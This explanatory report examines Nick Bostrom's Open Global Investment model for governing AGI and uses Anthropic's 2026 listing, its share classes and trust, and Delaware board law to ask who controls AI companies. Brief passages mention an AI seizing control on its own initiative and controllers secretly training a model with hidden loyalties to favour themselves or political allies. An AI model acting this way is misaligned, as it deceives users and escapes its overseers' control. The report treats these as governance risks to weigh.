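# Governing advanced AI through public companies, their boards and state regulation

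## The proposal and the terms it rests on

Open global investment (OGI) is a proposal for governing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Private companies would build the technology, and people and institutions anywhere could buy shares in them. Each company's host government, meaning the government of the country where it is legally based, would regulate the company and promise not to seize it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence*, set out the idea in a working paper in the summer of 2025.

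In the abstract, Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, names five features:

- wide international shareholding;
- a lower risk of expropriation, which covers seizure, forced sale, punitive taxes and rules that leave property worthless;
- stronger corporate governance than companies normally have;
- a framework for responsible AI development, defined by government and perhaps extended into a partnership between state and company;
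- further international agreements, as far as these are desirable and feasible.

He develops the five unevenly, and most of his argument concerns who may own the companies and how safe that ownership would be. The last of the five is worded as optional, and he says the details of regulation are outside the paper's scope.

Bostrom published version 1.0 on 10 July 2025. Version 1.11 followed in August, and Ben Pace republished it on the 27th on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI safety. Version 1.11 seems to be the latest. Xiaohu Zhu's Chinese translation of October 2025, *开放式全球投资作为AGI的治理模式*, follows an intermediate version, 1.10. The features, the worked example and the motives are the same in 1.0 and 1.11. In the later version, Bostrom cautions that OGI is an "ideal type" in Max Weber's sense, a pure form that reality only approaches, and not necessarily the best arrangement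 imaginable. He also appears to have added an appendix comparing the legal protection of property and treaties.

In a preamble for LessWrong readers, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", then corrects himself, saying that the status quo is an imperfect and partial approximation to it. Someone who accepts the model might therefore try to bring present arrangements closer to it, or resist changes that lead away from it, above all nationalisation. Bostrom suspects that resisting such changes is the more important use of the model.

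### Companies, owners and regulators

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually carries a claim on part of the profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings, though a company can issue several classes of share whose votes are not proportional to their claim on profits. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than running the business themselves. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions.

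Directors have a legal duty to inform themselves before they decide, and to act for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. American courts seldom second-guess a business decision that a board made honestly and on decent information, so an ordinary board already has considerable room to weigh things other than next year's profit. The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) has more room. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Whitehead recounts in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, completed its conversion into a PBC in October 2025, with its original non-profit foundation holding 26 per cent.

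In a public listing, a company's shares go on sale on a stock exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. The first such sale is the initial public offering, or IPO. "Public" here means open to buyers, not owned by the state. A listed company has to publish its accounts and the risks it sees in its business, which a private company can largely keep to itself. A company is widely held if its shares are spread over so many owners that none controls it. A listed company may not be widely held, because one founder with enough votes can control a company that has millions of shareholders.

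The remaining term, the regulatory state, means government that steers private firms through rules, licences and inspection instead of owning them. Medicines are the familiar example, and *Vlade naj UI urejajo, ne pa si jo lastijo*, an opinion piece in the Slovenian newspaper Delo whose title means that governments should regulate AI and not own it, compares AI with them directly. The US Food and Drug Administration checks that pharmaceutical companies' drugs are safe and that they work, and nobody expects it to invent better drugs than the companies do. OGI gives the host government a similar role in AI, though much more is at stake and the government does not yet have such an agency.

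### AGI Corp

As an example, Bostrom imagines an American company, AGI Corp, that leads the world in developing AGI. It trades on a stock exchange and may be either an ordinary corporation or a PBC. Individuals in the United States and abroad buy its shares, as do sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Foreign governments may also buy shares, including America's strategic rivals, perhaps up to a limit such as 20 per cent per country. Ideally, charities whose mission is to benefit all of humanity would hold a significant portion of the shares.

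Bostrom concedes that people without savings would have almost no influence as shareholders, though a government, a religious organisation or a charity could hold shares on their behalf. He thinks such people would probably have even less influence under a purely American state project or a company that stays in private hands.

AGI Corp itself decides what to build, whom to sell it to, at what price and on what conditions. It can decline to release a system it judges too dangerous. Its charter, the founding document that sets its rules of governance, could provide for a board that meets more often than usual and has its own resources for internal oversight. Bostrom gives the stronger board only two sentences in the example, although it is one of five headline features, and he does not say whom it would answer to.

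The host government, here the United States, has large powers over the company. It can forbid a product, halt the development of more advanced models until they meet safety and security standards, and insist on vetting technical staff against espionage. It can also support the company with tax breaks or by buying some of its stock. In the full version of the model, it would commit not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. AGI Corp would place some of its data centres in other countries to make these commitments harder to break.

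Other governments have weaker means of influence. They can vote their shares, regulate AGI Corp's products within their own borders and lobby the US government. If the United States broke its promises, they could, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory.

Replying to a critic on LessWrong, Bostrom argued that this division of powers has a potential safety advantage. Either the company or the host government could veto a dangerous system, whereas in a government-run project only the government could. He acknowledged that the matter is complicated when the danger is a company or government that wants to use AGI to take power.

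AGI Corp is an example of what Bostrom calls OGI-1, the version of the model with one leading company. Governments might secure its lead by subsidising it, passing rules that hold back its competitors (by restricting their access to advanced chips, for example) and waiving competition law so that it can buy them. In OGI-N, several companies compete without these measures, which is much closer to the present situation. Bostrom does not favour either version. Readers can easily miss this because his only worked example has a single company. In the LessWrong comments on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one reader's biggest objection was that the proposal confines AGI to a single entity, and the reply pointed out that the paper covers both versions.

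### Why companies

One of Bostrom's three motives for building on the company is that the institutions already exist. Courts, company law and investors' rights have been tested by long practice, and he thinks they may prove sturdier than a scheme invented specially for AGI. How much this is worth depends on the country. A LessWrong reader pointed out that property rights in China are weaker and more arbitrary, and that the state and the party interfere more in how companies run. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version of OGI would by definition give foreign investors reasonably reliable assurances, so the reader's point made that version less likely but not less desirable. This answer is consistent, but it implies that an American company also counts as OGI only to the extent that American assurances are reliable.

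Bostrom also wants powerful people to own shares in AI companies, because a politician, financier or foreign official who does so has a personal reason to defend the company's property rights and oppose its seizure. Rival states, which might otherwise feel only resentment, could buy shares and gain a vote and some hope of profit. In the interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (Gulan Media, 2026), he said that if Chinese investors own shares in American AI firms, and Americans in Chinese ones, each side gains something from the other's success. He claims only a marginal effect, and concedes in the paper that the participation now open to America's rivals is certainly not enough to make them abandon their own programmes. He adds that wide shareholding would spread profits and influence further than a closely held company would.

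The remaining motive for OGI is that it could happen soon. It needs no treaty or vast public budget, and the people who run, staff and finance the AI companies could accept it. If AGI is only a few years away, a better design that takes fifteen years to negotiate is of little use. One worry is that a plan incumbents accept so readily may not require much of them. Bostrom would probably agree that OGI requires less than an ideal plan would, but he insists on comparing it with options that have some realistic chance of being adopted.

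He compares it with three alternatives. In a "Manhattan project for AGI", one national government would own and run the work, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. A "CERN for AGI" would be a laboratory that several states jointly operate and control, like the European particle-physics centre. An "Intelsat for AGI" would be a treaty organisation with member states as its shareholders, like the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. People continue to develop such alternatives. In January 2026, for example, the research organisation Forethought published a working note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*.

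Bostrom wrote in the preamble that he does not have a very high level of conviction in his model and wanted it worked out so that people could compare it with the other models. In the comments he added that he could easily imagine coming to favour another approach because of new arguments or changes in the world. He does not address in the paper whether anyone should build AGI at all, and he accepts that a person who wants development to stop would not choose OGI. OGI also has no special remedy for an AI that tries to seize control on its own initiative, a danger he regards as common to every model on the list.

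Bostrom intends OGI mainly for the period between now and full superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in practically every field. After that, he expects governance to need fundamental rethinking. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that the arrangement would end on schedule, because a company that had become the most powerful in history could protect its own structure against any later reform. Bostrom hopes that OGI would shape the starting conditions for whatever follows, which is some reason to take the worry seriously.

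### From 2025 to the listings of 2026

When Bostrom described the status quo in June 2025, outside investors had only partial access to AI companies. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta were publicly traded, although a few people held the controlling stakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Large institutions from friendly countries could probably negotiate a purchase, and everybody else could get diluted exposure by buying shares in a listed company that had invested in one of them. Bostrom explained that such firms stayed private because disclosure might help competitors and founders might lose control. The cost of compliance, perhaps $100 million a year, was trivial for them. He also noted that few private investors could keep up once a company needed hundreds of billions of dollars.

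The need for capital has since grown to that size. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, followed on 19 November and raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if one excludes Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX because they also run many other businesses. OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing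 in 2027.

So the ownership half of the model is closer to being realised, though no one has adopted it as policy. It is still only partly realised, since Anthropic's offering covered about 7 per cent of its outstanding shares, based on the offering's proceeds and the company's value at the offer price. A listing also does not bind a government.

### Who controls the company, and who could take it

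The rest of this report is about who controls an AI company and who could take it from its owners. These questions are harder to answer together because a government with the power to stop a dangerous system could also ruin the shareholders. If the government promised to protect shareholders from every costly order, it would be unable to stop anything. Bostrom recognizes part of this problem when he writes that investors may need more safeguards as a government becomes more involved.

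In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-off 50 per cent tax on particular technology companies, payable in stock. The stock would go into a public fund with votes and board seats, according to Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of Big Tech* (2026). President Trump suggested in June that the federal government acquire stakes in AI companies, and a few weeks later, according to Delo, OpenAI reportedly proposed to offer it 5 per cent. Bostrom's distinction between tax and seizure is too unclear to settle which one Sanders proposed. He told a LessWrong commenter that only rates approaching 100 per cent would be confiscatory, but he also wants the host government to renounce special punitive taxes on an AGI company.

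Bostrom expected the temptation to nationalize to come from success, either because the company was making enormous profits or because its technology had become central to national security. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for nationalizing the companies if they fail, because their scientists and engineers are worth keeping together even if the companies may never be sustainably profitable. A wide body of shareholders who had just lost most of their money might not fight such a rescue very hard, so the protection Bostrom expects from investors' self-interest is weakest when the companies are failing.

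In Anthropic's listing, the seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. As The Tech Portal notes, public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

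## Who votes in a widely held AI company

Anthropic's public shareholders own a company that other people control, an extreme version of an old situation. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that many large American companies were in this situation simply because they had so many owners. Someone who owns a millionth of a company has little reason to study its affairs. Her vote will almost never change a result, and if it did, nearly all the benefit would go to other people. So she follows the board's recommendation, doesn't vote, or sells her shares. Managers end up proposing the directors whose job is to supervise them, and the shareholders approve the list.

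Bostrom wants wide shareholding to spread both profits and control, but it mainly spreads profits. Each share earns its fraction of a dividend however many other holders there are, whereas a vote is useful only as part of a majority, and ten million small holders seldom form one. As their holdings get smaller, large shareholders gain power, and so do the company's managers, who can write to all shareholders at the company's expense.

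The traditional remedy for bad management at a widely held company is a takeover. When the share price falls as a result, a buyer can acquire enough shares to replace the board, but only if the shares on sale carry enough votes.

### Votes without money

Bostrom suggests three share classes for AGI Corp, which all participate in profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share. He does not say how many shares each class would have, and the division of votes depends heavily on that. Suppose the company issues a million Class A shares, ten thousand Class B shares and a thousand Class C shares, and every share has the same claim on profits.

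| Class | Shares | Part of the equity | Votes | Part of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 98.9% | 1,000,000 | 47.6% |
| B | 10,000 | 1.0% | 100,000 | 4.8% |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 47.6% |

The Class C holders own about 0.1 per cent of the company but cast as many votes as the owners of almost 99 per cent of it. Another 101 Class C shares would give them an outright majority.

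Bostrom imagines that anyone in the world could buy Class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to founders and other key parties. On the numbers above, the two restricted classes could outvote everyone else while holding only 1.1 per cent of the equity. A foreign state that bought a fifth of AGI Corp through Class A, the limit he suggests for a single country, would still lose any vote on which the holders of B and C agreed.

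He calls his numbers illustrative and says that ideally both profits and votes should be widely distributed. But his five headline features include wide shareholding and do not mention votes, so a company could have all five while a few people ran it.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose.

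| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share; 49.9% of general votes for the whole class | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
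| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express, so any four can control the Class F share's votes. If the founders cannot agree, Founder LLC must split those votes in the same proportions as the Class A vote (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic cannot dilute the Class F share's 50.1 per cent of the general votes by issuing more stock. The founders also own roughly 240 million Class A shares each, so everyone else together has less than 49.9 per cent of the general votes.

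A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, or if the company removes him or her for cause. Lichtenberg reports that founders could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still keep their say over Class F. The founders' combined holding in the prospectus, about 1.7 billion shares including some options, is roughly an eighth of the shares outstanding at the listing. The remaining 2 per cent of that holding would be about a quarter of one per cent of the company. Founders who kept only that much would be close to the Class C holders in Bostrom's illustration, except that they would have a majority.

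Anthropic added Class F late. It published all seven drafts of its prospectus, and the first left control with the trust and had no founders' share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its leaders extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. A month later, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking existing shareholders to approve the plan.

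Just before the listing, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, holders of voting preferred stock (the type that outside investors usually buy) elected one director, and the trust elected the other four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026). Under the new rules, Class F and Class A vote together on the Amodeis' two seats and on a third, for which Anthropic had not yet named anyone when The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* described the draft. With 50.1 per cent of the vote, the founders decide all three. Outside investors therefore lost their one guaranteed director, and in return they got shares that they could sell on an exchange.

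### The trust, the staff and the partners

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial interest in the company, and its Class T share has no end date. In October four of its five seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. NDTV Profit notes that they have authority only through the directors they elect and remove, so dismissing the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would take four directors willing to do it.

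People outside the company do not know exactly how secure the trust is. When loops wrote in early October, the trust's founding agreement was not public. The company's certificate of incorporation at that time gave other shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, but loops presumed that the agreement did. After reading the later prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Class E presumably has its limited votes for this purpose. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while a good part of the staff supports it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports his view.

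Amazon and Google, the largest business partners, hold Class N stock, which gives them the same right to profits as ordinary shareholders but no ordinary votes. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock generally converts to Class A and gains a vote, though Class A as a whole still has 49.9 per cent of the votes. The partners also have influence that doesn't come from voting. According to the prospectus's exhibits, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If the company needs the $30 billion, it may pay more attention to Google's targets than to a shareholders' resolution.

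Bostrom hoped that charities with a mission to benefit humanity would own a significant portion of an AI company. The same exhibits show that two charities own Anthropic shares, but Dario Amodei votes those shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, where they carry no ordinary votes. Public causes may therefore receive a good deal of Anthropic's money, and the founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity would add much more. But none of these arrangements gives an independent charity the influence over the company that Bostrom had in mind.

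Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, calls a company "controlled" if one holder or group has more than half of the voting power for electing directors. According to a Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL, the trust's power over the board puts Anthropic in this category and excuses it from some of Nasdaq's usual rules. Anthropic uses the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating committee. Financial Express reports that most of the directors are independent and that only independent directors sit on the audit and pay committees, so Anthropic does not use the full exemption.

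### After the founders

Class F lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. It has no other time limit and could last for decades. Control would not pass to the public shareholders when it lapses, because the trust keeps its four seats. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, an arrangement that American companies once used widely to fend off hostile takeovers and have largely abandoned. Even voting together, the public shareholders could win at most three of the seven seats, and only as each group came up for election.

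Anthropic has also planned for someone with no commitment to its mission acquiring the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. How much that duty would restrain directors chosen by a hostile holder is a question about boards rather than votes.

### The sale, and the other listed companies

Investors still paid $83 a share, above Anthropic's announced range of $70 to $78. Anthropic also raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to about 980 million, The Tech Portal reports. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion, not counting the private placements. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their stock, and the founders up to a year.

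Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for retail investors, people buying for themselves. The allocation is large in dollars, but it is at most about 196 million shares, or about 1.5 per cent of the company. More small investors will buy shares as insiders sell.

Extra votes for insiders have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns explain why investors keep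 accepting the terms, but they do not show that insiders' votes improve a business, because founders with very promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes.

The older listed companies that develop leading AI models use a simpler method, which is to issue classes of shares with different voting rights. Alphabet has shares with one vote, ten votes and no votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the ten-vote shares, and together they had a little over half of all votes in 2025. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg had about 60 per cent of the votes through ten-vote shares, though he owned a far smaller part of the equity. Such shares ordinarily lose their extra votes when sold, so founders who sell their shares gradually lose control. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders' votes do not depend on their economic stake, a point the company warns about, according to UA.News' *Anthropic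 founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

Meta has tried to secure Zuckerberg's position by changing its share structure, and Legal 500 reports that opponents challenged the change in Delaware's Court of Chancery in late October 2026. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, are in the same court over their attempt to add founder control seven years after listing. Anthropic wrote its version of founder control into its charter before selling shares to the public, which the newsletter recommends to every founder.

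SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it listed. The Straits Times contrasts this with Anthropic's plan, which spreads power among seven colleagues who have stayed together for five years. Anthropic also has a rule for what happens if the seven disagree. But none of these four companies is widely held in the strict sense, because buyers of ordinary shares own part of a company that is controlled by its founders, or in Anthropic's case by its founders and a trust.

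### If no founder had control

Even in an AI company with one vote per share and no controlling founder, small investors would have limited influence, partly because many of them own shares through index funds, which buy every company in a stock market index roughly in proportion to its size. The fund's manager usually votes those shares. Three American firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, dominate this business. Bostrom cites a 2017 estimate that large index-fund managers held about 25 per cent of the voting power in the S&P 500, the index of 500 leading American companies. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst projected in 2019 that the three firms' share of the votes could reach 40 per cent within two decades.

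Because many small shareholders never vote, the three managers' quarter of the votes is a larger share of the votes cast. In a company without a controlling founder, they would often decide a close contest. Some of them now let clients choose between voting policies, which gives savers a little influence. Even so, index funds fit awkwardly with the international side of OGI. Bostrom counts people who invest through index funds and pension funds as participants in AGI, and they would participate financially. But if a Brazilian teacher's pension fund tracks an American index, three firms in New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts may well vote on her behalf.

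Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. If index-fund managers came to hold a quarter of the Class A shares, they would cast about 12.5 per cent of the general votes and have no say over the trust's four directors.

### What controllers could take

Tunnelling occurs when a company's controllers divert its value or powers at the expense of the other shareholders. In an ordinary case, a controller makes the company overpay a firm that he owns privately. If he owns 10 per cent of the company and diverts $100 million, he loses $10 million as a shareholder and gains $100 million as the owner of the other firm. If he owns a quarter of one per cent, the diversion costs him only $250,000. A controller can therefore gain more from tunnelling as the gap between his votes and his equity widens.

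The controllers of an AI company could carry out a kind of tunnelling without moving any money. They might keep the most capable model for their own use, or train a system to give them better advice than it gives anyone else or to favour their political allies. A critic of Bostrom's proposal complained that xAI had biased its chatbot Grok towards the Republican Party, and warned that the builders of a superintelligence could shape it to benefit themselves over everybody else, including the other shareholders. Auditors looking for suspicious payments would find none, and the share price might even rise. Shareholders can sue controllers who breach their duties, but they would first have to discover the breach, and many of the people it harmed might own no shares.

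Bostrom replied that tunnelling is always a concern in companies, but that government officials, university department heads and charity executives also misuse their positions. The objection therefore counts against OGI only if there is reason to think the problem is worse in companies. When the critic asked whether research on corruption could settle this, Bostrom doubted it. He thought the answer might depend mainly on how much one trusts the particular people likely to lead AI companies, compared with those likely to run a government programme.

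A secret government programme could conceal a model with hidden loyalties at least as easily as a listed company could, which is a fair reply to people who prefer a state project. Bostrom notes in his paper that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman did not know of it as vice-president.

But the answer doesn't help in choosing between versions of OGI, because someone may prefer companies to governments and still prefer a company whose shareholders can dismiss its leaders. Voters in a working democracy can also remove a government at the next election, while shareholders have no date on which they can remove Anthropic's founders. If everything depends on the character of particular people, well-tested institutions contribute less to the case for OGI than Bostrom suggests elsewhere. The rules on votes then matter a great deal, because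 they determine who those people are and how long they stay.

His point that both the company and the host government can veto a dangerous system does not help much here either, because controllers who secretly trained a model to serve them would not ask for approval. An employee, an auditor or a regulator would have to discover what they had done before the company or the government could veto the model.

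### The case for founder control

An AI company may one day need to do something that costs its shareholders a great deal, such as withholding its best model for a year. Ordinary shareholders might replace a board that did this, or sell to a buyer who would. Founders with a secure majority don't face either risk. Anthropic has made some choices of this kind. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity, and chose not to build commercially attractive image and video generators so that it could keep its computing power for research and safety. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports.

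However, the trust already provided much of this protection. Under Delaware law, a board has to approve a merger or charter change before shareholders vote on it, and the trust chooses most of Anthropic's board. Without Class F, public shareholders could not have forced a sale of the company, but they could have elected three of the seven directors and refused a merger or charter change that the board wanted. Class F takes those powers away. It is best justified as insurance against the trust itself. Trustees choose their own successors, and a future group might be more sympathetic to investors or simply less careful. The founders could then refuse to vote for a charter change that weakened the mission. The worry is reasonable, but relying on Class F to address it means trusting seven executives with very large shareholdings more than trustees who have none.

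Votes also protect a company only against its shareholders. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within twelve months, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, so it has to keep selling whoever elects the board. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, because it thinks this would be useless unless the whole industry slowed too. He also concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. This position is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, and shareholders are not the cause.

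Shareholders may also want more caution than the founders do. For years, activist investors tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat any proposal he disliked. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. If Anthropic's founders resisted a similar demand, its public shareholders would have no more power to overrule them than Meta's had.

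## What a reformed board could do

Shareholders who cannot outvote a company's founders depend on its directors to restrain the founders. Bostrom wants a stronger board but says almost nothing about its design beyond more frequent meetings and resources for internal oversight. He doesn't say what the resources would be, which decisions would need the board's approval, or what would happen to directors who neglected their work.

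The boards of large American companies meet about eight times a year. Weekly meetings would help directors follow a fast-moving company, but directors would still hear mainly what managers chose to tell them. Whether they could act on it depends on company law, which for Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta is the law of Delaware. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware but do little business there.

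### What the law allows and requires

Under the business judgment rule, a court that hears a complaint about a board's decision starts with a presumption in the directors' favour. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, cite a 1924 Delaware case for the principle and note that most jurisdictions have the rule or an equivalent. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly careless in informing themselves.

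So the directors of an ordinary corporation could withhold a profitable model for a year, provided they had studied the matter and could connect the delay to the company's long-term interest. That connection is seldom hard to make, since a disaster could ruin the company. Bostrom notes that public resentment could give directors a business reason to offer some tools free or at cost. But the same rule protects directors who read an alarming safety report and honestly decide to release the model anyway. Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies use this option.

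Directors' duty to monitor comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company that had paid doctors for referring patients. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system to inform them whether the company is obeying the law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up such a system or consciously ignore the information it provides.

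Very few claims met this standard until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

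An AI company whose directors had no regular way to learn about dangerous test results would look rather like Blue Bell. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, urges lawyers to apply the lessons of corporate experience to AI even though the problems seem new. However, directors' duty to monitor mainly concerns whether the company obeys the law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the signs of huge losses on subprime mortgages, because it regarded those losses as business risk. Food and aircraft makers must follow detailed safety rules, but an AI company might build something very dangerous without breaking any. If the host government wrote such rules for AI, directors would have a duty to see that the company followed them, so a stronger board depends partly on regulation. Lawsuits over this duty also usually come after the harm,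 which is a serious weakness if the harm is a catastrophe.

### Can a foreign government sue?

Bostrom says other governments could sue a PBC in American courts if it failed to advance its mission sufficiently, but this is true only of governments that own shares. Section 365 of Delaware's company law, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the public benefit and the interests of people affected. But under the same section, these provisions give directors no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, but no person or state can sue merely as a member of humanity or a representative of part of it.

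Section 367 lets shareholders sue to enforce the balance if, alone or together, they own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $2 trillion, 2 per cent would cost $40 billion, so Anthropic's listing reduced the minimum by a factor of about 20,000. At the offer price of $83, a government would need roughly 24,100 shares to sue.

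American courts generally hear claims from foreign governments that the United States recognises. If the government sued on the company's behalf, as is usual for claims against directors, it would also need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision it was challenging.

Winning would be harder, because a PBC director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Court of Chancery first applied this safe harbour on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes how MPower failed to raise equity in late 2024, when its loans required it to have at least $17 million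 in cash by the end of January. Two lenders that already owned about a quarter of its common stock offered new money in return for the right to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each. The last financing round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. Conversion would give the lenders about 85 per cent of the company, and they could also name a majority of the directors.

A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and other shareholders sued because they thought the committee had not looked hard enough for a better one. The *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, requires directors of an ordinary Delaware company to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders when they sell control. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this could not be the goal of directors who must balance three interests. He dismissed the claims because the shareholders had challenged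 only the search for a better price, and had not alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the mission or the other people affected. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that he also suggested the committee would have survived stricter review, but left open whether such review applies to PBCs.

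Under the ruling, an AI company's directors could refuse the highest bidder if they thought it would be careless with the technology. The ruling is less useful to a government that wants to enforce the company's mission, because the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* wanted more money for shareholders and the case did not test what happens when a board neglects the public benefit. A board would probably be safe if its minutes showed that it had considered humanity's interests and then chosen the profitable option, and Cooley advises boards to keep such minutes. More cases are likely, since nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs trade on public markets or plan to, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

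Shareholders can also ask to inspect a company's books and records before suing, and the court twice noted that the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* had not done so. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal board materials. A government shareholder might still gain more from inspecting those materials than from suing.

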